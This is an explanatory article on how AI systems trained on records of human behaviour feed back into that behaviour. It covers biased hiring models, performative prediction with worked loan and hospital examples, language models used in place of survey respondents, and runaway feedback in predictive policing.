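# Feedback loops between AI and the society it learns from: how models trained on past behaviour shape future behaviour

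## How a model learns from past behaviour and how its output returns to the record

In artificial intelligence, a feedback loop occurs when a system's output affects the data that it or its successor later learns from. Most widely used AI systems learn from records of human behaviour, such as purchases, clicks, loan repayments, hiring decisions and written text. People act on the output of these systems, and some of those actions enter the records that engineers use to build the next version. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisements always influenced what people chose. They argue that AI recommendations differ in their reach, speed and the trace they leave, because a platform can log both its suggestions and the choices that follow, and can retrain its models with little human oversight.

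### Once round the loop

A customer might buy four crime novels and a cookbook from an online bookshop in a year. The shop's database would record those five purchases, but not the poetry she borrowed from a library or the history book she would have bought if she had come across it.

The shop's engineers fit a model to the purchases of all their customers to predict which book a given customer will buy next. This kind of model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Fitting it, or training it, means having a computer change those numbers a little at a time until the formula's predictions match the record as closely as possible. The model learns a distribution, meaning how often each possible case occurs. If 300 of every 1,000 sales are crime novels and two are Icelandic sagas, the model will rate crime likely and sagas very unlikely for most customers. It will also make poorer predictions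 about the few people who do buy sagas, because it has so few examples of them.

The shop then shows each customer the twenty books with the highest scores, and the customer buys another crime novel from her list. She may have wanted it anyway or bought it because it was on the screen, but the database records the sale the same way. At the end of the month the engineers retrain, which means that they fit the model again, or fit its successor, on newer data. The new sale raises the novel's score slightly, so more customers see it, which completes one cycle of the feedback loop.

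### Predictive models, recommendation systems and language models

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a number or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. A person or an automatic rule turns that output into a decision, often by using a threshold, such as lending if the chance of repayment is above a certain level. The model therefore affects the record through decisions about people.

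A recommendation system also makes predictions, but it uses them to rank many items for one person, who then chooses. It affects the record through those choices. On some platforms people choose many times a day, so this kind of loop can repeat quickly.

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge collection of text. They then adjust it towards answers that human or automated raters prefer, a step known as preference training. Because language models both learn from text and produce it, a web page written by one model can enter the next model's training data even if the page changed no reader's behaviour. A credit-scoring model learns from borrowers' records, so its scores affect later training data only through what lenders and borrowers do.

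### Where the record can go wrong

Distortion can enter at three places, one of which is observation. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point out that a hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of people the firm hired, and a lender's model only about the repayments of people who got a loan. Police data have the same gap for streets that officers do not patrol. Pagan and colleagues add that this problem is absent when new cases enter the data whatever the decision was, because the decision then does not feed back into the model's training.

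Behaviour itself can also change. Pagan and colleagues separate a change in the person from a change in what the system measures about the person. A news recommender may shift a reader's opinions. It may also leave her opinions unchanged but alter her measured interests, because the time she spends on each topic depends on which articles the system showed her. An engineer looking only at the reading times could not tell which had happened.

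The third place is the data file, where model output can mix with the observations. This output can be synthetic text, but it can also be a decision that a model influenced. In the Actuaries Institute's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop*, Hugh Miller describes a tool that rated UK visa applications green, amber or red. Its builders fitted it to past visa breaches, with country of origin among the inputs. When they updated it, they counted refusals as breaches too. Officers were more likely to refuse applicants from groups the tool had flagged, so a nationality's risk rating could rise without any new breaches. The government dropped the tool in 2020 under threat of legal challenge. Miller bases his argument on how the updating worked and gives no figures for how far the ratings moved.

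### Copying, one-way influence and closed loops

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

Copying means that a model reproduces a pattern in its training data, which can happen without a feedback loop. A researcher can show copying by comparing the model's output with its training data, and can strengthen the evidence by changing the data and checking that the output changes too.

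One-way influence means that a model's output changes what people do, with no evidence yet that the change reaches later models. Showing this influence requires comparing people who received the output with similar people who did not, preferably with people assigned to the two groups at random. Observing a platform's users gives weaker evidence, because customers who follow a bookshop's recommendations may already be keener readers than those who ignore them.

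In a closed loop, behaviour that a model has changed enters later training data and changes a later model's output. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, a researcher would have to record the recommendations that users saw, the users' reactions, and the retraining on those reactions at every turn of the loop. Existing data typically show what users chose but omit the recommendations they saw beforehand, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models.

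Even with a full record, researchers would need to compare the model with one trained on data without the earlier model's influence. Two successive models that both favour crime novels may each have learned the same steady human taste from the data. Much of the research therefore relies on simulation, where researchers can switch the loop on and off but must assume how people choose.

### A hiring model fitted to past hires

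Suppose a firm has hired mostly men as engineers for ten years and fits a model to predict which applicants it would hire. Words that are more common on women's resumes will tend to lower an applicant's score, even if the firm deletes every mention of sex. If the firm then uses the model for another ten years without retraining it, the model will keep copying the old pattern and mark down a new group of women each year.

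An early case, from university admissions, involved rules that a person wrote by hand. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to do the same. By 1979 it agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95 per cent of the time, which the school took as proof that it worked, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) said that the program added no bias of its own and reflected what was "already in the system". Its close agreement with the panel therefore also showed how closely it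 reproduced the panel's discrimination.

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known machine-learning example. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The article attributed the bias to the training data, ten years of resumes that came mostly from men. The tool marked down resumes containing the word "women's" and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but, according to NYSSCPA's *Amazon discards computer program for vetting resumes* (2018), did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can copy past bias, but it is poor evidence that the tool changed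 who got hired and no evidence that its output fed back into later training data.

A model can also change the proportions found in past decisions. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, replayed applications for professional jobs at one large American firm. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of the people whom recruiters picked for interview. A standard model, which picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired, cut that share to 4.2 per cent while raising the share of women. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were less certain from the data, raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3 per cent. Li and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent of the recruiters' picks were hired, against 32 per cent for the standard model and 27 per cent for the second. They updated both models with new outcomes during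 the exercise, so the fall to 4.2 per cent does not isolate the effect of learning from the firm's past decisions. They could also observe outcomes only for people the firm had interviewed.

Developers can also push a model away from the record it learned from. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen language models with paired resumes, varying the name at the top to signal race or sex. The direction of the bias reversed between model generations. Gao and colleagues find this consistent with changes that developers made between 2023 and 2024 to the later stages of training, after the models had learned from their text. The newer models were still biased, but the reversal shows that past behaviour alone does not determine a model's output.

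The hiring model becomes a closed loop only if its choices return as data. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru (2019) argues that the model favours applicants from groups that already do well at the firm. Those applicants get the jobs and succeed more often because the workplace suits them. Their success then becomes training data that confirms the original preference. Each step is plausible, but Gebru presents no measurements of this loop in a hiring system.

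### Loops that amplify and loops that dampen

Gebru's loop amplifies: each turn strengthens the pattern it started from. Other loops dampen the pattern. When a traffic service forecasts a jam on the main road, some drivers take another route, and the jam is smaller than forecast or never forms. Engineers who retrain on that day's traffic will find the main road clearer than it would have been without the warning. (Systems theorists speak of positive and negative feedback, but many people hear those words as praise and blame.)

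Dampening can be harmful too. In traffic simulations that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, navigation services could increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once enough drivers used them, because easing traffic on one road can crowd others. Miller gives an example from workers' compensation. A model identifies injured workers who are likely to be off work for a long time, the insurer gives them better treatment, and they recover sooner. These workers then look low-risk in the new data, so an insurer that relied on the retrained model might withdraw the treatment that had helped them. Miller proposes setting aside a sample of cases, ideally at random, as a control group.

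Pagan and colleagues produced both kinds of outcome in simulations of one simple recommender, which showed an item to users whose predicted interest was above one half. In one version, users who did not see the item left the platform, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, then stayed at about that level rather than disappearing. In another version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new clicks corrected the estimate until almost no error remained. This correction depends on the simulation's assumption that new clicks reveal what users really like.

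### Individual and collective diversity

Homogenisation means that different people's choices, texts or ideas become more alike. It is easy to miss because it can happen while each person's own choices become more varied.

Suppose ten readers each read only one kind of book, and no two read the same kind. A recommender then introduces them all to crime, biography and science fiction, and they come to read those three in equal amounts and nothing else. Individual diversity, the variety in one person's choices, has risen from one kind to three, while collective diversity, the variety in the whole group's choices, has fallen from ten kinds to three. Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* gave an early account of how this happens: recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading similar people to the same ones.

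The result depends on how concentration is measured. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases fall evenly across items and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all of them. For the ten readers as a group, it rises from 0 to 0.7, but for each reader it stays at 0 because the individual version measures only how evenly she spreads her purchases among the items she has already chosen. A reader who divides her purchases equally between two kinds of book therefore scores the same as one who divides them equally among fifty.

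Using that measure and simulated shoppers based on real Amazon purchases, the 2025 study found that individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell. The same team qualified the finding in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which added data on music listening. After two simulated years, people who relied more on recommendations often made more evenly spread choices than people who relied on them less. But over the months of the simulation, individual diversity fell at every level of reliance, from total to none, so recommendations alone cannot explain the narrowing. Part of it must come from how the simulated people choose without recommendations, drawing 80 per cent of their options from current bestsellers and their own past purchases.

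## Predictions that change what they predict

If enough drivers believe a traffic warning and avoid the road, the warning turns out to be wrong. Long before machine learning existed, economists and sociologists argued about whether anyone can predict the behaviour of a society that hears the prediction.

### The old dispute over public forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory. In the 1920s, many of his contemporaries hoped to predict the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they would fail. Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, an economic forecast with enough authority and reach can alter what it predicts, because firms and households act on it and their actions change the economy. He concluded that economic theory and statistics could not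 produce valid forecasts on their own.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case and named it the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour is false when it begins, but anyone who looked only at the outcome would think it had been true.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied mathematically to Morgenstern in a 1954 paper on prices, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote as ŷ, and the candidate wins a share R(ŷ) once voters have read the forecast. For the forecast to come true, the pollster needs a fixed point, where ŷ = R(ŷ). If voters like to help the underdog, R(ŷ) might be 0.70 − 0.4ŷ. A published forecast of 60 per cent would then give the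 candidate 46 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would give her exactly 50.

The three economists showed that such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument can be drawn as a square with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve for R runs from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

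This answered Morgenstern in principle but gave the pollster no practical way to find the right forecast without knowing R. It also did not settle whether a forecast that comes true is a good one to publish.

The sociologists of finance Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options "made itself true", because traders used it and prices moved towards it. (The Merton in the formula is the son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton.) *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) sets out the distinctions that MacKenzie drew afterwards. People may merely use a model, the model may change what they do, or it may make the world resemble the model more closely. The paper claims that machine-learning systems in use at least change what people do, which is one-way influence.

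### Putting the reaction into the mathematics

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning and called it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosopher J. L. Austin. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying so.

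Standard machine learning treats the distribution of the data as fixed. The symbol θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on cases from a distribution D. An engineer looks for the θ that makes this error as small as possible. In performative prediction, the data also depend on the model, so deploying it with parameters θ produces the distribution D(θ).

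The performative risk of a model θ is its average error on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces, written PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model θ is at a stable point if no other model has a lower average error on D(θ), so engineers who retrain on those data get the same model back.

These two goals can lead to different models, because a stable model only has to perform better than the alternatives on data that its own use produced. Finding the optimum means judging each alternative on the data it would have produced if it had been used instead. Engineers can check for stability by collecting current data and retraining, but current data do not show how people would have reacted to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges what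 they already believe.

Repeated retraining means choosing each new θ to minimise the error on the data that the previous θ produced. Perdomo and his colleagues proved in 2020 that this process settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly people react. If engineers change the parameters by one unit, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε units. The shift is measured in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the cases would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

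The other two symbols, γ and β, describe the error function, which is bowl-shaped when plotted against θ. γ is the bowl's smallest upward curvature. A steep bowl keeps new data from moving the best model far. β is the most that the bowl's slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Together they limit how far each retraining can move the best model, relative to the previous move. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most that fraction. The proof also requires the error function to curve upwards everywhere, and those of large neural networks generally do not.

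### A loan that costs more when the model predicts default

A lender charges more interest to borrowers whom its model rates as riskier, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Take a group of borrowers who look identical in the lender's records. Suppose that each defaults with probability 0.10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the risk that the model predicts for them. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

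The lender first predicts that 10 per cent of borrowers will default, based on old records of loans at the basic rate. It raises the interest rate accordingly, and 15 per cent default. After retraining on the new records, it predicts 15 per cent and raises the rate again, and 17.5 per cent default. The predictions climb towards 20 per cent, where the prediction equals the default rate it produces, since 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

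The model's score is the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction, averaged over borrowers, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. For this score γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the example ε is 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance to 20 per cent.

| Predicted risk | Borrowers who default | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
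| 10% | 15% | 0.130 |
| 15% | 17.5% | 0.145 |
| 17.5% | 18.75% | 0.1525 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

The expected squared error is 0.10 + 0.3θ, so it rises with every retraining. Each new model fits the latest records better than the old one did, but does worse on the records it then produces.

An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes at the stable point would find nothing wrong, because the model predicts that 20 per cent will default and 20 per cent do. Half of those defaults happen only because of the higher interest rate, but the lender's data does not show this.

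If the lender announced a risk of 0 per cent, it would be wrong by ten percentage points and would fail the auditor's test. But its squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.10, because half as many people would default. Squared error is the sum of two parts. The squared gap between the prediction and the true probability would add only 0.01, while the uncertainty about which individuals will default would fall from 0.16 to 0.09 as defaults became rarer.

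Agreement between predictions and outcomes is therefore a poor test of a model that affects those outcomes. The squared error can also mislead, because it would be low even if nearly everyone defaulted, as long as the model predicted it. It also doesn't measure what the lender earns or the borrower pays.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which means fitting current data better, and steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the loan example, a switch from 20 per cent to 0 would look like a mistake on current data because the error would rise from 0.16 to 0.20. The error would fall to 0.10 only after borrowers responded to the lower rate. A firm with power over many people can steer them for its own benefit, for instance by using a recommender to make its users' tastes more predictable.

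The lender could also estimate the chance of default at each possible interest rate, which would show how many defaults the rate itself causes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that this might solve the pricing problem, but they think it would be harder to deal with applicants learning what the model rewards and changing how they pay to suit it. If applicants do this, the patterns in the old records stop holding.

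Retraining can also never settle on an accurate prediction. Suppose that a hospital gives extra care to patients whom its model rates as likely to return, and that the share who return is 0.60 − 1.2θ, where θ is the predicted share. A prediction of 25 per cent leads to a readmission rate of 30 per cent, a prediction of 30 per cent leads to 24, and a prediction of 24 leads to 31.2. Each retrained model misses by more than the last, although a prediction of about 27 per cent would be accurate.

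### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

The 1954 proofs relied on continuity, which fails in many institutions. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then make a large difference to the student.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) removed the assumption and supplied the missing method. He proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes. When predictions are calibrated, events given a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. His guarantee can also cover many subgroups at once.

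The method is based on a game in which a forecaster states a probability and an opponent then chooses the outcome. Statisticians already had algorithms whose average error becomes small even if the opponent tries to make the forecasts wrong. People reacting to a prediction cannot be harder to forecast than such an opponent. After n rounds, Perdomo's forecaster keeps all n prediction rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary learning.

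The proof covers predictions that change the outcome but not the recorded facts about a person. It can apply to a school's predictions about a student, whose past grades stay the same whatever the school predicts, but not to a lender's predictions if applicants rearrange their finances in response.

Perdomo then showed that well-calibrated forecasts can still predict poorly. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between one half and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. Their squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst possible in this example.

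A forecast of either 0 or 1 would bring the squared error down to 0.01, because the event would happen 1 per cent of the time after a forecast of 0 and 99 per cent of the time after a forecast of 1. If the event is a student's graduation, the choice between these forecasts matters a great deal, but squared error gives no reason to prefer either.

Perdomo notes that designers can write the outcome they want into the error function, but someone then has to decide what to aim for. Kehrenberg and colleagues would not want forecasters to do this for elections, the case Simon considered. They recommend against modelling how voters react to forecasts and using that model to adjust the forecasts, even if this made them more accurate. They argue that an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters.

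### What researchers have observed in deployed systems

Observing D(θ) directly would mean deploying several models and recording how people respond to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected such a record. The record would cover responses only to the models that had been deployed, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Collecting it could also take a long time, since a bank's customers might need years to change their finances and apply again.

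Most experiments therefore start from a real but static dataset and add an assumed reaction. Researchers usually assume that applicants change their details to get a better decision unless doing so is too difficult or expensive. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works and likewise found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed solutions on theoretical models or synthetic data. They call for case studies that compare those solutions in real use.

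There is better evidence for the more basic claim that predictions affect outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites research on how credit ratings alter a client's finances through the interest rate, and how house-price estimates by the property site Zillow affect sale prices. In medicine, Fybish and Susnjak cite evidence that pessimistic expectations in resuscitation decisions affect whether patients survive.

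These are cases of one-way influence, but a loop might follow if the models are retrained. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, a model retrained on those deaths may rate similar patients as even less likely to survive. If a hospital prevents readmissions, the retrained model may rate its high-risk patients as safe, like the injured workers who recovered sooner. Fybish and Susnjak describe both possibilities, but the retraining step is inferred from the mechanism rather than observed across successive models.

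Even detailed records may not show how much a prediction changed the outcome. A lender's model predicts default from facts such as income, and low income may cause defaults whatever the interest rate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if every borrower with the same facts gets the same prediction, the data cannot, in general, separate the prediction's effect from the effect of those facts.

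They also identify conditions that make it possible. One is some randomness in the predictions, so that similar borrowers get different rates. Another is rounding predictions into bands, which can put two nearly identical borrowers in different bands. In both cases the lender has to store the prediction along with the outcome. If it does not, and the effect of the predictions is linear, the error from ignoring that effect grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the squared difference between the old model's predictions and the new one's. Past data are therefore least reliable when a lender is considering a very different model.

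### Language models in place of survey respondents

Simon's pollsters had to ask people, but some researchers and firms now put survey questions to a language model instead, a method called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, such as a woman in her thirties with a certain income and party affiliation, and ask it to answer as she would. They repeat this for many descriptions and treat the results as a survey.

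If the simulation works, it copies people's existing views. It could become a closed loop if organisations acted on simulated opinion, people's views changed as a result, and those views were used to train later models. The validation studies compare simulated answers with real ones and do not test for such a loop.

Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) credits them with showing that GPT-3, given short demographic backstories, could reproduce distributions of opinion from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

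Other researchers soon found problems, which *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) summarises. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers matched the opinions of some demographic groups more closely than those of others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that answers depended on the order and labelling of the options. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated responses could misrepresent how much opinion varies in the whole population and within groups.

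A more practical measure, from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is the number of randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to get estimates as accurate as the model's. This number is r = V/G, where V is the variance of a single person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error, both averaged over many questions.

On 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models predicted how people answered as accurately as a sample of between 6 and 23 respondents would, depending on the model. Assuming that people choose every option equally often was as accurate as a sample of 4, and using another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10. A sample of 23 people typically misses by about ten percentage points on a question that splits 60 to 40.

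The best model's accuracy varied widely around this average. It was more accurate than a sample of 23 respondents on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. It was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents on surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover populations less well represented online.

Pooling the models barely helped, because they made mostly the same mistakes. All sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 per cent of the time. A pollster who checks one model against another could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

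### Simulated people vary too little

A survey also has to show how widely people differ, and simulated samples do badly at this. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated answers varied less than real ones on every item it tested. Overall, they had about 24 per cent of the variance of the human answers. They came closest on attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, with about 70 per cent, perhaps because the models' training data covered that disagreement well.

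Simulated surveys can also underrepresent uncertain people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites a comparison in which human respondents chose "not sure" 16 per cent of the time and synthetic respondents 4 per cent. On one question, however, the models overused the middle category, placing between 56 and 86 per cent of respondents there, compared with 38 per cent of real people. As the paper's title suggests, changing a prompt so that the model matches individuals more often can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate.

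Part of the trouble is asking the model to play one person at a time. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Meister and colleagues that language models describe a distribution of opinion better than they simulate it. Asking the model what percentage of people would agree therefore tends to work better than asking it to answer as each of a thousand people. Bang and colleagues used the direct question for most of their models, and found that simulating a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently improve on it.

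Percentages don't show which answers go together, though. A simulated population could contain the right numbers of churchgoers and socialists but far too few churchgoing socialists. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests for this by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a point. Its score is the 95th percentile of the distance from real respondents to the nearest simulated one, divided by the 95th percentile of the distance between real respondents. Using the 95th percentile makes the score depend on the people the simulation represents poorly. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

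Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the US part of the World Values Survey, where lower scores are better. A crude baseline that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring how one person's answers relate to each other, scored 1.16. A simple statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04.

Both baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. The six models were also fairly small or cheap. Larger models and more reasoning brought some scores close to or below the crude baseline, but none of the tested settings beat the model with correlations.

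*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that training on real survey data markedly improves predicted distributions of answers, including for questions and groups that were not in the training data. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that agents built from interviews with real people are also more faithful. Both approaches need people to answer survey or interview questions first.

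### Opinions after the training data end

The models may have seen the results of older surveys during training. Bang and colleagues found a likely instance in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American study, but between 13 and 79 on the six other survey programmes. They therefore collected 250 questions from polls held in October and early November 2026, after developers had trained all sixteen models.

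The models predicted these new polls as accurately as a sample of between 7 and 49 respondents would, which was better than they did on the older surveys. But the new polls came mainly from the United States and western Europe, where every model was more accurate, so this does not show that the models are better at predicting new opinions. A new poll can also measure old opinions. One American poll repeated 44 questions within five weeks, and the earlier results alone predicted the later ones as accurately as a sample of 286 respondents would, so most of those opinions had hardly moved. A model can do well on such questions by describing what people thought before its training ended.

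*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models predict changes in survey answers. It used 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair showing how one country answered the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. In one pair, the share of French respondents who strongly agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 16.5 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2020. The researchers asked six models to predict the percentages for each year.

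Where opinion had shifted noticeably between two years, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the real result from the same one of those years in 80 to 87 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Each prediction was closer to the result for its own year in only 9 to 15 per cent. The models' predictions moved in the right direction for the larger shifts but underestimated their size, and naming the year in the question did little to improve the predictions overall.

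For each model, Saha and colleagues had already removed the quarter of questions on which it showed the least knowledge of the country, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models they tested included GPT-5.4 but none of the strongest available by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Real answers from the same survey improved the simulations far more than adding models did. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents when it had no survey results to work from, and about 50 when Bang and colleagues showed it the real results for half the questions. Showing it answers from other pollsters in the same week made almost no difference. When Bang and colleagues gave it the earlier result for a repeated question, its prediction differed from that result by less than one percentage point on average and was as accurate as a sample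 of 390 respondents.

A pollster could reasonably use a model in this way to get more out of a small survey. Replacing the survey would be riskier, because it would remove the answers that make the simulation accurate. If opinion then changed, a model that repeated the last known result could look as reliable as the lender's model at its stable point, because there would be no new interviews to check it against.

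## Decisions that determine what evidence is collected

A pollster who replaces interviews with a language model has chosen to stop collecting evidence. In other settings, evidence goes uncollected without anyone choosing this, because a decision based on a model also determines whose outcomes are recorded. Examples discussed earlier include streets that police do not patrol and applicants whom lenders or employers reject. Similarly, prison authorities learn about reoffending only from the prisoners they release.

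This is selective observation, and it can mislead a model even if the predictions change nobody's behaviour, unlike in the earlier loan example, where a higher interest rate pushed some borrowers into default. Two districts could have the same amount of crime both before and after the police adopt a model. If officers visit only one of them, their records will show crime only there, and a model fitted to those records will send them back.

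The fullest research on this problem concerns predictive policing, which means using data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. PredPol, reportedly the most widely used product in the United States, came out in 2011 and grew from work by professors at the University of California, Los Angeles. For each shift it gave officers a map of boxes, 500 feet on each side, where it predicted crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe its algorithm, which comes from research on earthquakes. The predicted crime rate in region r at time t is

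λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)).

Here μ_r is the region's usual rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the region, at times t_i. Each crime raises the prediction for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ sets the size of the rise, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula has no term for race or income, but the sum includes only crimes that reached police records.

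### Drug records in Oakland

Checking whether police records misrepresent crime requires a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. For most crimes, no such measure exists for individual neighbourhoods. Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group chose drug crime because a national health survey covers drug use. Their article *To predict and serve?* (2016) combined that survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square of the city.

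Drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. No patrols had yet followed the predictions and changed the records, so the algorithm was copying a disparity already in them.

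In a separate test for a feedback loop, they raised the number of recorded crimes by 20 per cent wherever the algorithm would have sent officers, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. They described the software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

Lum acknowledged in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) that the comparison with the health survey assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this assumption by noting that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. It adds, correctly, that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. But the loop does depend on the 20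 per cent figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. Oakland's police were not using PredPol.

### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues set out to explain why such a loop can run away. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the record of past crime and the chance that her next patrol goes to A.

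The police in the model are idealised. Officers find crime at exactly the true rate in any area they visit, and prejudice does not affect what they notice or record. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so each should get half of the patrols. The urn's long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls, so it need not settle at one half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black, the share will very probably settle within about three percentage points of its starting value, 62 per cent. The officer collects new evidence in proportion to the old, so the original imbalance stays.

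Now suppose she finds a crime on 10 per cent of her visits to A and 11 per cent of those to B. B should get 52.4 per cent of the patrols. If the urn starts half red and half black, 1,000 visits to each area will add about 100 red balls and 110 black. Black balls then make up slightly more than half of the urn, so she goes to B more often and finds more crime there. Whatever the current split, the new balls favour B more strongly than the existing ones do. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all of the patrols.

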